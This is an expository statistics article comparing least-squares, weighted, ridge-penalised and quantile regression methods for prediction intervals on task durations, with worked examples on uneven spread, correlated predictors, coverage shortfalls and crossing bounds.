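*Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (2024) argues that fixed-length intervals are too wide when the spread is uneven. This is true on average here, since the OLS interval is 61 minutes wide and the true percentiles average 54 minutes apart. But for large tasks the OLS interval is too narrow, which is the more serious error for a planner.

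Sometimes the two bounds should even slope in opposite directions. An example in the scikit-learn documentation uses 100 invented observations with a mean of 10 + 0.5x and a standard deviation of 0.5 + 0.5x. The 95th percentile rises by 1.32 per unit of x, while the 5th percentile falls by 0.32 because the growing spread outweighs the rising mean. An OLS interval cannot represent this because its two bounds run almost parallel.

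Quantile regression reaches 90% coverage at each size only if its formula is right and there are many records. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) found in experiments that its coverage at particular predictor values can be poor in finite samples. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) combines quantile regression with conformal calibration, which corrects overall coverage.

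### Repairing the OLS interval

The comparison so far is unfair to least squares, because an analyst who sees that larger tasks vary more would seldom use the standard interval unchanged. Several good adjustments are available, and each requires an assumption about how the spread changes with task size.

The simplest way to make least-squares intervals widen with task size is to fit OLS to the logarithm of duration, with the logarithm of size as the predictor, and exponentiate the bounds of the prediction interval. This assumes that the spread is proportional to the typical duration and that durations are lognormal. If tasks in the running example were lognormal with the same means and standard deviations, the interval for a task of size x would run from 5.9x to 15.5x minutes. These are the exact 5th and 95th percentiles, so quantile regression could not improve on them.

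The durations in the example are normally distributed, so the log interval would run from about 5.3x to 17.0x, while the true percentiles are 5.1x and 14.9x. Its coverage would be about 93% at every size, much more even than the standard interval's. However, about 6% of tasks would fall below the lower bound and only 1% above the upper one, because taking logarithms of these durations makes their spread constant but skews their distribution.

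Taking logarithms can also overcorrect. In Yoshihara and Kim's surgery records, the standard deviation was a larger percentage of the mean for simple operations than for complex ones, so simple operations would vary more on the log scale. Intervals based on one pooled variance would then be too narrow for simple operations and too wide for complex ones, the reverse of the problem that logarithms were meant to fix.

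Weighted least squares keeps durations in minutes but gives less weight to tasks that vary more. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ)² / wᵢ²

where wᵢ is proportional to the standard deviation expected for task i. In the running example, the right choice is wᵢ = xᵢ. The fit then estimates a spread of 3 minutes per unit of size, and with many records the interval becomes 10x ± 4.9x minutes. This matches the quantile lines, provided that the planner multiplies the estimated spread by the new task's own size.

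Weighting also makes the fitted line more precise. With 100 records, it reduces the standard error of the slope from 0.70 minutes to 0.45, and OLS would need about 2.4 times as many records to match that. Cameron says the precision lost by keeping OLS is often not large, but here the spread is ten times as wide for the largest tasks as for the smallest.

The interval will be inaccurate if the weights are wrong. For example, if the analyst assumed that the standard deviation grows with the square root of size, coverage would still be almost 100% at size 1 but only 78% at size 10.

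When the weights are unknown, the analyst can estimate them by modelling how the variance changes with size. One way is to fit OLS and then regress the absolute residuals on size. For normal errors, the average absolute residual is about 0.8 standard deviations, so dividing the second fitted line by 0.8 gives an estimate σ̂(x) of the standard deviation at each size. The analyst then refits the first line with weights 1/σ̂(x)², and the 90% interval is roughly ŷ ± 1.645 σ̂(x).

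This still assumes normal errors, but the analyst can drop that assumption. Dividing each residual by σ̂(x) puts all tasks on the same scale, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of these rescaled residuals can replace −1.645 and 1.645. The method still assumes that the rescaled residuals have the same distribution at every task size. If they do, and the formulas for the mean and spread are right, the interval matches the true quantiles. It fails when the shape of the distribution changes with size, for example if small tasks vary symmetrically but large ones have a long tail of delays. Quantile regression can follow such a change because it fits each bound separately.

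If the spread is constant but skewed, an analyst can get the two bounds even more simply by adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of the OLS residuals to the OLS line.

### What quantile regression costs

Quantile regression makes fewer assumptions than least squares, so it needs more records to be as precise when those assumptions are true. Suppose n tasks have the same predictor values and normally distributed durations with standard deviation σ. There are two obvious ways to estimate the 95th percentile.

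One is to calculate the sample mean plus 1.645 sample standard deviations. In large samples, the variance of the mean is σ²/n and that of the standard deviation is σ²/(2n). The two are independent for normal data, so the variance of the estimated percentile is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1.645²/2) = 2.35 σ²/n

The other is to read the 95th percentile directly from the records, which is what quantile regression does when there are no predictors. Squaring Arellano's formula for the standard error gives a variance of τ(1 − τ)/(n f(q)²). For a normal distribution, the density f(q) at the 95th percentile is 0.103/σ, so the variance is

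0.95 × 0.05 × σ² / (0.103² × n) = 4.47 σ²/n

Both variances are proportional to 1/n, so the direct estimate needs about 4.47/2.35 = 1.9 times as many records to be equally precise. With 100 tasks of size 5 from the running example, assuming normality lowers the standard error from 3.2 minutes to 2.3.

Brazauskas (2009), in *Quantile estimation and the statistical relative efficiency curve*, derives this ratio for any quantile level. If z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the quantile, and φ(z) is the standard normal density there, the efficiency of the direct estimate is

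(1 + z²/2) × φ(z)² / (τ(1 − τ))

At the 95th percentile, the direct estimate has a relative efficiency of 0.53, so it needs 1.9 times as many records as the least-squares estimate to be equally precise. This ratio is lowest, about 1.5, near the 20th and 80th percentiles. It is 1.6 at the median and 3.8 at the 99th percentile. The same figures hold for lognormal durations.

Quantile regression loses more precision relative to OLS away from the centre of the data. According to the documentation of the statistics package EViews, when errors have the same distribution everywhere, the variance formula for quantile regression coefficients is the OLS formula with τ(1 − τ)/f(q)² in place of the error variance. At τ = 0.95 with normal errors, this term is 4.47σ², so the upper bound has variance 4.47σ²h, where h is the leverage at a given task size. The OLS bound has variance σ²h + 1.35σ²/n, with the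 second term coming from estimating the standard deviation. At the average size, h is 1/n and the ratio of the two variances is again 1.9. If sizes from 1 to 10 are equally common, the ratio rises to 3.2 at either end.

These comparisons assume constant spread, which is the best case for OLS. *Improved Quantile Regression Estimators When the Errors Are Independently and Non-Identically Distributed* (Yüzbaşı, Asar and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for uneven spread, which uses the density at each task's own quantile. For 100 records from the running example, the formula gives a standard error of about 8.6 minutes for the 95th percentile at size 10. Weighted least squares would reduce this to 5.1 minutes, given the right weights and the assumption of normality. The OLS bound is 19 minutes too low however many records there are, so quantile regression is clearly better than OLS here, though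 worse than a correct model of the variance.

How to weigh these errors depends on how much the analyst trusts the assumed distribution. *Parametric Models vs. Empirical Distributions and Ordinal Regression* (2026) compares the two approaches by estimating the share of outcomes below the true median in simulated samples of 25 to 1,000 records. When the data were normal, a fitted normal distribution had a lower mean squared error than a simple count at every sample size. When the data were skewed with two peaks, the normal fit was biased, and it was less accurate than the count above 200 records because more data did not remove the bias. The simulation covers only the middle of the distribution. In the tails, direct estimates are less efficient, but assuming the wrong shape can also cause larger errors.

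The planner could also choose a different pair of quantiles. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) points out that infinitely many intervals have the same overall coverage, and that the narrowest ones generally lie where outcomes are denser, which makes their endpoints easier to estimate. For right-skewed durations, an interval from the 2nd to the 92nd percentile might be narrower than one from the 5th to the 95th. But 8% of tasks would exceed its upper end, rather than 5%, so it wouldn't help a planner who mainly needs a safe upper bound.

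### Testing for uneven spread

An analyst can first test whether the spread of durations depends on the predictors. Koenker and Bassett proposed a test in 1982 that compares the slopes of quantile regressions at different quantile levels. The slopes are all equal when the predictors shift durations without changing their spread or shape.

Fitted slopes always differ somewhat by chance, so the test compares the differences with their standard errors. The scikit-learn documentation also fits quantile lines to 100 observations with skewed errors of constant spread. It notes that the lines should ideally be parallel, but would look parallel only with more data or less extreme quantiles.

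The analyst first fits the model at several levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The null hypothesis is that each predictor has the same slope at every level, which SAS's *The QUANTREG Procedure* writes as β₂(τ₁) = … = β₂(τₖ). The intercepts may differ. For one predictor and two levels, the test statistic is

W = (difference between the slopes)² / (estimated variance of that difference)

With more slopes or levels, a matrix formula combines all the differences into W. If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, W follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each equality tested. Comparing the slopes of four predictors across three levels gives eight degrees of freedom. R Documentation's *anova.rq* describes a function in the programming language R that divides W by its degrees of freedom and reports the result as an F statistic.

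In the running example, the slopes at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 differ by 9.9 minutes per unit of size. With 100 records, the standard error of this difference is about 1.5 minutes, so W would be around 44. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so the test would almost certainly detect the uneven spread. The standard error depends on the density of durations near each quantile, which is hard to estimate in the tails. EViews offers several ways to estimate this density, and bootstrap methods that avoid the problem by refitting the model to random resamples of the records.

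Other tests for constant spread don't need quantile regression. White compares the robust and usual variances of the OLS coefficients, which should be roughly equal when the spread is constant. Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, replace the pinball loss with squared errors weighted differently above and below the line. The resulting lines behave much like quantile lines but are easier to calculate, and comparing their slopes gives another test. Both methods square the errors, so a few extreme durations affect them more than they affect Koenker and Bassett's test.

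None of these tests is enough on its own to choose a method. With few records, or with correlated predictors that make each slope less certain, a test may miss differences in spread that matter to the planner. Comparing straight lines can also miss a spread that is greatest for medium-sized tasks, since the upper and lower lines may still be parallel. With thousands of records, a test may detect a difference in slopes too small to change any schedule, so the planner should also check how many minutes the bounds would move.

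A significant result from a heteroscedasticity test may also mean that the model lacks a predictor. King and Roberts note that an omitted variable can look like heteroscedasticity. If large tasks vary more only because some of them need outside approval, the planner could record which ones do and get narrower bounds for the rest.

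## What changes when predictors are correlated, and does ridge regression help?

Correlated predictors make coefficients uncertain in quantile regression as much as in OLS. Ridge regression makes the coefficients steadier, but it still estimates an average, so it doesn't fix bounds that have the wrong width. An analyst who has both problems can add a ridge penalty to quantile regression.

*A Case Study on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (2020), which uses quantile regression, describes multicollinearity as always a potential issue in software engineering data.

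### The variance inflation factor

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much correlation with the other predictors increases the variance of a coefficient. Davino, Romano and Vistocco (2022), in *Handling multicollinearity in quantile regression through the use of principal component regression*, give the formula for predictor j as

VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

where Rⱼ² is the share of that predictor's variance that a regression on the other predictors explains. With only two predictors, it is their squared correlation.

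Suppose the predictors are the number of files and the number of lines that a software change will touch, with a correlation of 0.95. Then R² is 0.9025 and the VIF is 1/0.0975, or about 10.3. The standard error is larger by the square root of the VIF, so it is about 3.2 times what it would be without the correlation. The VIF rises from 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 to 50 at 0.99. Analysts generally treat a VIF of 10 or more as a problem.

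For example, suppose a team has records of 100 changes. Both predictors are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A change takes 100 minutes on average, plus 10 for each standard deviation of files and 10 for each standard deviation of lines. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 minutes at every size.

The correlation raises the standard error of each OLS coefficient from 2 minutes to 6.4, so estimates from different batches of records would mostly fall between about −3 and 23 minutes.

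The sum of the two coefficients is much more certain than either one. Its standard error is 2.0 minutes, while that of their difference is 12.6, because few changes have one predictor high and the other low.

### Why forecasts suffer less than coefficients

If a new change is one standard deviation above average in both files and lines, its forecast depends only on the intercept and the sum of the coefficients. The forecast's standard error is 2.8 minutes, lower than the 3.5 minutes it would be with uncorrelated predictors, because the records contain many changes of this kind.

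A change that renames one function throughout a program might be one standard deviation above average in files and one below in lines. That combination is unusual, although neither value is unusual on its own. The forecast depends on the difference between the coefficients, and its standard error is 12.8 minutes, 4.5 times as large as for the first change.

*Comparisons of penalized least squares methods by simulations* (Zhang, Yin and Xiong, 2014) measures error in the coefficients separately from error in the fitted values. The error in the coefficients is the average of (b − β)′(b − β), where β is the vector of true coefficients and b is the vector of estimates. The error in the fitted values is the average of (b − β)′X′X(b − β), where X is the matrix of past predictor values. For OLS with p coefficients and error variance σ², the error in the fitted values equals pσ² however strongly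 the predictors are correlated. Errors in the coefficients are large only in directions where the records hardly vary, so they have little effect on forecasts for similar tasks.

A planner who only wants forecasts for tasks like the past ones can therefore often ignore multicollinearity. It matters when the planner wants to know how much time each extra file adds, or when the correlation between predictors changes. For example, a team that starts using a mass-renaming tool will have many more changes with high file counts and low line counts.

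### What ridge regression does

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the least-squares criterion. For n records it minimises

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − b₀ − b₁x₁ᵢ − b₂x₂ᵢ)² + k(b₁² + b₂²)

where k is the penalty per observation. The intercept b₀ has no penalty. For centred data, the solution is

b = (X′X + nkI)⁻¹X′y

where I is the identity matrix. OLS has the same formula with k = 0. When predictors are strongly correlated, X′X is nearly singular, which means that its inverse contains very large numbers. Adding nk to its diagonal makes these numbers smaller.

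The effect is easiest to see by separating the sum of the predictors from their difference. With a correlation of 0.95, the variance is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 along the sum and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 along the difference, after scaling both directions to unit length. A formula in *Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2017) for the expected ridge estimate implies that ridge multiplies the OLS estimate in each direction by

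variance / (variance + k)

With k = 0.05, ridge keeps 1.95/2.00 = 97.5% of the OLS estimate along the sum, which is well measured, and 0.05/0.10 = 50% along the difference, which is poorly measured. If OLS gave coefficients of 16 and 4, ridge would give 12.75 and 6.75, which are closer to the true values of 10 and 10.

The standard error of each coefficient falls from 6.4 minutes to 3.3. The estimates become biased, but only by a quarter of a minute here, because the true coefficients are equal. The bias would be larger if files and lines had very different effects, because this penalty halves the estimated difference between them. For the renaming task, ridge with this penalty has a lower average squared error than OLS unless the true coefficients differ by more than about 22 minutes.

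Ridge makes little difference for changes that follow the old pattern. On average, it reduces the standard error of the forecast from about 3.5 minutes to 3.0. But individual durations vary by 20 minutes around their mean, so the total squared forecast error falls by less than 1%.

Asar and Genç (2015), in *On Some New Modifications of Ridge Estimators*, write the error in the ridge coefficients as a variance, which falls as the penalty rises, plus a squared bias, which grows. Some penalty always gives a lower total than OLS, but which penalty does so depends on the unknown true coefficients and error variance. One common rule replaces these with OLS estimates and sets nk to pσ̂²/Σb², where p is here the number of penalised coefficients. With the example's true values, this rule would give k = 0.04.

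Asar and Genç tested several such rules in simulations with 5,000 repetitions. With four predictors and 50 records, the average squared error of the OLS coefficients rose from 0.42 to 0.87 and then 4.72 as the correlation between predictors rose from 0.81 to about 0.90 and then about 0.98. The rule above reduced these errors to 0.30, 0.50 and 1.65. The simulations favoured ridge because the true coefficients lay entirely in the direction where the predictors varied most, which is where shrinkage did least harm.

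Results on real data were less favourable. Asar and Genç applied nine new rules to a data set on spending in five countries, and seven of them had a higher estimated error than OLS. The worst was a rule that had performed best in most of the simulations with low error variance.

Ridge also keeps every predictor in the formula. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, only three of eight predictors had any effect, and methods that could drop predictors did better than OLS and ridge at most levels of correlation. OLS and ridge did better when the weaker predictors also had moderate effects.

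### Does quantile regression handle multicollinearity?

Quantile regression helps with outliers and heavy tails, but it does nothing about correlated predictors, even though analysts sometimes list multicollinearity among the reasons to use it. *Improving Estimations in Quantile Regression Model with Autoregressive Errors* (Yüzbaşı, Asar and colleagues, 2017) does so for data on deaths and air pollution, along with outliers, heavy tails and errors that are correlated over time.

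When the errors have the same distribution at all predictor values, the large-sample covariance matrix of the quantile regression coefficients is the OLS matrix, σ²(X′X)⁻¹, with a different constant in place of σ². Both covariance matrices contain the same nearly singular X′X, so the VIF is 10.3 for either method.

The formula for uneven spread also weights each task, but this generally does not help separate the effects of files and lines, because the two are still correlated.

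The problem is usually worse for outer bounds, because the VIF multiplies a variance that is already large. In the example with 100 changes, each coefficient in the 95th percentile regression has a standard error of about 13.5 minutes, compared with 6.4 for OLS. The upper bound has a standard error of about 6 minutes for the change with many files and many lines, and about 27 minutes for the renaming task.

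OLS prediction intervals at least widen for unusual combinations of predictors. The 90% interval is about ±34 minutes for the first change and ±39 for the renaming task. A quantile regression bound includes no margin for its own uncertainty. If its errors are roughly normal, about 6% of changes like the first would exceed a bound that only 5% should exceed, but about 16% of changes like the renaming task would.

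Davino and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in simulations with 100 observations and three predictors. They raised the correlation in steps, ran 1,000 simulations at each step and estimated standard errors by refitting the models to random resamples. The standard errors rose with the correlation, more for quantile regression than for OLS, and most at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Uneven spread made the increase larger. When outcomes were skewed, the increase was smaller at the lower quantiles and much larger at the upper ones. Durations are usually skewed to the right, so the upper bound of a planner's estimate is likely to be the most affected.

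Quantile regression can still have smaller standard errors than OLS. In a second example, Davino and colleagues used artificial records of 632 customers, in which online visits and online transactions each had a VIF of about 34. Median regression gave lower standard errors than OLS for all nine predictors, probably because a few extreme customers increase the OLS error variance but hardly affect the median. Correlation still inflates the standard errors in median regression, but from a smaller starting value.

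Their remedy is to replace the predictors with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of them, and fit quantile regression to those. For files and lines, the components are proportional to the sum and the difference. If the analyst keeps both, the forecasts are unchanged. They become steadier only if the analyst drops the difference, which means assuming that it has no effect. Ridge is a milder version of this because it halves the estimated effect of the difference.

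### Why ridge doesn't repair the bounds

Ridge estimates the mean duration, so the analyst has to add a margin to get an interval. If the margin comes from one pooled residual variance, the interval is nearly the same width for every task, the same fault as with OLS.

More advanced versions of ridge don't necessarily change this. *Optimized two-parameter heteroscedastic-adjusted ridge estimators for linear regression model* (2025) proposes a method for data with both multicollinearity and uneven spread, but the method is designed to lower mean squared error, not to produce bounds. An analyst could instead combine ridge with the repairs described for OLS, such as taking logarithms or modelling the variance, but these need the same assumptions about the spread as before.

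Ridge can help with the part of an interval that allows for unusual combinations of predictors. That part depends on the leverage h, which is 0.02 for the change with many files and many lines and 0.41 for the renaming task. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that leverage becomes sensitive to small changes in the data when predictors are highly correlated, and that adding a ridge penalty to the leverage formula reduces this sensitivity. It suggests calculating leverage with the chosen penalty and again with twice that penalty, then increasing the penalty if the ranking of the cases changes substantially.

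### Adding a ridge penalty to quantile regression

Ridge-penalised quantile regression minimises

Σ pinball loss + λ Σ bⱼ²

where the second sum leaves out the intercept. The squared penalty turns the linear programme into a quadratic one, which standard software can also solve. *Asgl* (2021) describes a Python package that offers this penalty and several others. Analysts usually standardise the predictors first, since otherwise the strength of the penalty would depend on whether they count lines in ones or in thousands.

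The lasso is a common alternative that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, which can set some coefficients to exactly zero. If predictors are strongly correlated, it may keep one and discard the rest. When Davino and colleagues applied the lasso to their customer records, only online transactions still had a statistically significant effect. The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties.

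As λ grows, all the slopes approach zero and the best intercept approaches the overall τ-quantile of past durations. In the limit, every task in the running example, with sizes from 1 to 10, would get the same 90% interval, from about 9.5 to 118 minutes.

This interval still contains 90% of all tasks. When the intercept is not penalized, about a fraction τ of past tasks must lie below the fitted bound for any λ. But the interval no longer adapts to task size. It would contain nearly all tasks of size 5, but it is about twice as wide as necessary for them. Its upper end is the flat 118-minute bound discussed earlier, which is too low for the largest tasks. About 43% of tasks of size 1 would fall below its lower end.

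Smaller penalties have the same effect to a lesser degree. The interval is wider for large tasks because its two bounds have different slopes. The penalty pulls both slopes towards zero, which usually brings them closer together, so the interval widens less as tasks get larger.

The table compares the four methods, assuming a standard OLS or ridge interval with one pooled variance.

| Method | What it estimates | Coefficients when predictors are correlated | Interval when large tasks vary more |
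|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Mean duration | Unbiased but erratic | Nearly constant width |
| Ridge regression | Mean duration | Steadier but biased | Nearly constant width |
| Quantile regression | Chosen quantiles | Erratic, usually most of all in the tails | Widens with task size |
| Ridge-penalised quantile regression | Chosen quantiles, pulled towards the overall ones | Steadier but biased | Widens with task size unless the penalty is too large |

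### Choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation with the pinball loss. They divide the past tasks into, say, ten groups and pick a list of candidate penalties. For each candidate, they fit the bound to nine groups, measure the pinball loss on the tenth, and repeat this until every group has been left out once. They then refit the bound to all the records, using the penalty with the lowest average loss.

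*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) uses this method for a quantile of financial losses, with a lasso penalty and ten groups of consecutive observations. Consecutive groups also make sense for task records, because tasks from the same week or project tend to resemble each other. If similar tasks were spread over all ten groups, the held-out tasks would be too easy to predict.

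Overall coverage can't replace the pinball loss for choosing the ridge penalty, since even completely flat bounds can have the right coverage. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) studied fits with many predictors, whose bounds often cover too few new cases. Raising the ridge penalty until the bounds covered close to 90% of left-out cases typically shrank the coefficients too much. Adjusting both the penalty and the quantile level gave more accurate coefficients for every number of predictors they tried. The simulation used uncorrelated predictors, so it doesn't show how well the method works with correlated ones.

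Each bound needs its own penalty. Near its minimum, the average pinball loss curves in proportion to the density f at the quantile. In large samples, a penalty of k per observation therefore multiplies the estimate in each direction by roughly

f × variance / (f × variance + 2k)

In the example with files and lines, a penalty of 0.0005 would shrink the coefficients for the median as much as ridge shrank those for the mean, leaving 97.5% of their component along the sum and 50% along the difference. At the 95th percentile, where the density is about a quarter as high, the same penalty would leave about 91% and 21%, so it would flatten the upper bound considerably more than the median.

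However, separate penalties make the bounds more likely to cross. *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that fitting each quantile with its own lasso penalty produced crossing quantiles in over 30% of predictions on new data. The paper's method instead selects the same predictors at every quantile level.

There are quicker ways to choose the penalty. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) uses quantile regression with a lasso penalty to combine 25 electricity price forecasts. For each percentile, it tries 20 penalties and picks one using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of coefficients and doesn't need held-out data. *A Comparison of Performances of the Estimations of the Bias Parameter* tests formulas for the ridge penalty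 in quantile regression and finds that two, from 1976 and 2003, had the lowest squared errors in its simulations.

### Tests of penalised quantile regression

*Pretest and Stein-Type Estimations in Quantile Regression Model* (Yüzbaşı, Asar and colleagues, 2017) compared penalised and ordinary quantile regression on simulated data. Each data set had 50 records for fitting, 50 for choosing the penalty and 200 for testing. Three of the eight predictors affected the outcome, with coefficients of 3, 1.5 and 2. Neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.5. The table gives some of the published errors, and the last column adds the error from setting every coefficient to zero.

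| Errors and quantile level | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net | All coefficients zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, τ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Normal, τ = 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Lognormal, τ = 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Chi-squared, τ = 0.75 | 2.19 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The paper defines these figures as average absolute forecast errors, but they are too small for that. The normal errors had a standard deviation of 3, so even a forecast from the true coefficients would have been off by 2.4 on average. The figures are consistent with average absolute errors in the coefficients, and the last column is based on that interpretation.

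On this reading, all three penalties helped, especially at the upper quantile with right-skewed errors. But in the chi-squared case, ridge was barely better than setting every coefficient to zero. In a second simulation with 15 predictors and chi-squared errors, ridge had an error of 0.433 at all three quantile levels. Coefficients of zero would give the same result, so the penalty had apparently stopped the forecasts from varying with the predictors at all. The lasso and elastic net did better, probably because most of the true coefficients were zero.

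The simulation provides little evidence about multicollinearity, because its correlations imply a variance inflation factor (VIF) of at most 1.7. The penalties helped mainly because there were few records and several irrelevant predictors.

The data on deaths and air pollution are a better test. They cover 508 weeks in Los Angeles in the 1970s, with eight predictors and VIFs of up to 7.7. On test data, Yüzbaşı and colleagues found that a ridge penalty reduced the average absolute error of median regression from 2.39 to 2.22, or 7%. At τ = 0.75 the error fell by 26%, from 3.08 to 2.28, but absolute error is the wrong measure for that quantile because it tends to be lowest for forecasts near the median. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a bound that is too low.

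Keeping only temperature and carbon monoxide reduced the median's error to 1.88, a larger improvement than ridge achieved. The comparison may make this smaller model look better than it is, since Yüzbaşı and colleagues seem to have chosen its predictors using all the data before setting any aside for testing.

Yüzbaşı and colleagues got a similar result with records of 263 baseball players, averaged over 999 random splits into training and test data. Ridge reduced the error at the median by only 1%, from 4.23 to 4.19, while a model with three predictors had an error of 3.89. A planner with several measures of task size could therefore first try keeping only one, or standardising and averaging them, and compare the resulting model's pinball loss on held-out data with that of a penalised model.

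## Do the bounds hold as often as they promise?

Bounds from quantile regression usually hold for a smaller share of new tasks than intended. The shortfall is small when there are many past tasks for each predictor, but it can be serious when there are few. Conformal calibration, which adjusts the bounds using tasks left out of the fitting, corrects the shortfall on average if new tasks resemble old ones.

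### Why coverage falls on new tasks

Fitting a line at τ = 0.95 puts about 95% of past tasks below it no matter how poor the model is, so coverage on those tasks shows almost nothing about coverage on new ones. With many predictors, the line can also fit a few slow tasks by using predictors that had nothing to do with the delays, and new tasks will not repeat those coincidences.

Errors in the slopes reduce average coverage even when they are as likely to put the bound too high as too low. In the running example, the 95th percentile for tasks of size 5 is about 75 minutes. A bound 7.5 minutes too high would cover 98.4% of them, and a bound 7.5 minutes too low would cover 87.4%. The average is only 92.9% because more of these tasks fall in the 7.5 minutes below the 95th percentile than in the 7.5 minutes above it.

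Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the size of this effect. With d predictors and n past tasks, an upper bound fitted at level τ covers roughly this share of new tasks:

τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

With 30 predictors, 300 tasks and τ = 0.9, coverage is about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, so 14% of new tasks overrun instead of 10%. At τ = 0.95, coverage is about 90.5%, so nearly twice as many tasks overrun as intended. Lower bounds also miss too often, so an interval meant to contain 90% of tasks would contain about 81%. To keep the shortfall at τ = 0.95 to one percentage point or less, a planner would need at least 45 past tasks per predictor.

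The formula applies even when the true quantile is linear and the analyst has included the right predictors. It assumes that the predictors are normally distributed and that the errors have the same distribution at all predictor values, though the error distribution can have almost any smooth shape. In simulations with 100 predictors, the formula was accurate when d/n was small.

Linear models had smaller shortfalls on real data. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% upper bounds to six data sets, and only one showed a clear shortfall. That data set had 100 predictors and 1,599 records, and its bounds covered 88.6% of new cases, compared with the 87.5% predicted by the formula. Neural networks did much worse because they can fit the records more closely. Bounds from the largest networks covered between 63% and 88% of new cases.

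Gibbs and colleagues simulated linear models with 300 observations at τ = 0.9. With one predictor, the bounds missed about 10% of new cases, as intended. The bias was visible with 15 and 30 predictors. With 90, the bounds missed more than 20% of new cases; the formula gives 22%.

### Correcting the shortfall

The simplest correction is to fit the bound at a higher level than the one wanted. Setting the formula equal to the target τ and solving for the level gives

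τ′ = (τ − d/(2n)) / (1 − d/n)

For 30 predictors, 300 tasks and a target of 0.9, the planner should fit at about 0.944. (Gibbs and colleagues print the denominator as 1 − d/(2n), which would give 0.895. This must be a misprint, since it would lower the level.)

Gibbs and colleagues choose the level from the data instead, so they don't need the formula's assumptions. They leave out one observation, fit the bound to the rest and check whether the one left out falls below it. They repeat this for every observation and pick the level at which the share of left-out observations below their bounds is closest to the target.

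Doing this directly would take 300 fits for each candidate level, but they show that a single fit is enough. Every linear programme has a companion problem, called its dual, which here has one variable per observation. The sign of each variable shows which side of the line its observation would fall on if the line were fitted without that observation.

Raising the level restored coverage only when there were at least ten observations per predictor. With fewer, even a level close to 1 left too many misses, so Gibbs and colleagues added a ridge penalty. They also tested two other methods. One adds a constant to the bound, again with a ridge penalty. The other includes the new case in the fit with a trial value for its outcome, which requires a separate calculation for each new case.

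They compared the methods on two data sets. For crime rates, they fitted the bounds to 400 communities and tested them on the other 1,594. For the number of times readers shared a news article, they fitted the bounds to 200 articles and tested them on 2,000 others. Ordinary quantile regression covered too few new cases as the number of predictors grew, while all three corrections covered about 90% of them. Adjusting the level or adding a constant gave the narrowest intervals. The third correction gave wider intervals, but its misses depended less on the predictors.

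### Bounds that cross

Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, and when there are few records, the bounds can cross within the range of real task sizes. Suppose a small batch from the running example gives a lower bound of 6 + 4.5x minutes and an upper bound of −6 + 15.5x. At size 5, the interval is 28.5 to 71.5 minutes, which is reasonable. At size 1, the lower bound is 10.5 minutes, which is higher than the upper bound of 9.5.

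The usual remedy is to sort each task's forecasts so that the higher number becomes the upper bound. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, proved that sorting an estimated quantile curve brings it closer to the true one. In the example, both bounds move a minute closer to the true values of 5 and 15 minutes. But the sorted interval, 9.5 to 10.5 minutes, is still far too narrow. A planner should treat crossing as a sign that the bounds are unreliable for such tasks, even after sorting.

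Crossing can come from chance errors or from a formula that is too simple. If the formula is too simple, Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend adding terms such as powers of the predictors. An analyst can also fit all the quantiles together under a constraint that forbids crossing.

Estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles seldom cross because the two are far apart. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* reports very few crossings in tests with neural networks on 11 data sets. Estimates of closer percentiles, such as the 90th and 95th, are more likely to cross.

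### Extreme quantiles

Out of 300 past tasks, about 15 will have taken longer than a bound at τ = 0.95, and only three longer than a bound at τ = 0.99. With so few tasks above it, the 0.99 bound can move a long way because of one unusual delay.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest having at least 30 observations beyond the quantile before using the usual normal approximation for its error. That means 600 tasks for the 95th percentile and 3,000 for the 99th. *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (2019) gives a lower threshold of 15 to 20 when the predictors are continuous, and reports that those who proposed the rule considered it conservative.

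Extreme-value methods estimate a far quantile by assuming a shape for the tail. They often assume that the share of tasks exceeding a duration falls as a power of that duration. A bound that tasks exceed one-tenth as often is then 10^ξ times as long, where ξ is the tail index, which the analyst estimates from the longer tasks. If the 90th percentile is 100 minutes and ξ = 0.3, the 99th percentile is about 200 minutes.

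The result depends heavily on the index ξ. A value of 0.2 would give 158 minutes, and 0.4 would give 251. For most schedules it is safer to choose a less extreme level and plan separately for the rare long delays.

### When the true bound is not a straight line

A straight line can have the right overall coverage and still be wrong for most task sizes. Suppose the durations of tasks of size x are normally distributed with a mean of 30 + x² minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The true 95th percentile is 46.4 + x². With many records, a straight line fitted at τ = 0.95 approaches 28.9 + 11x.

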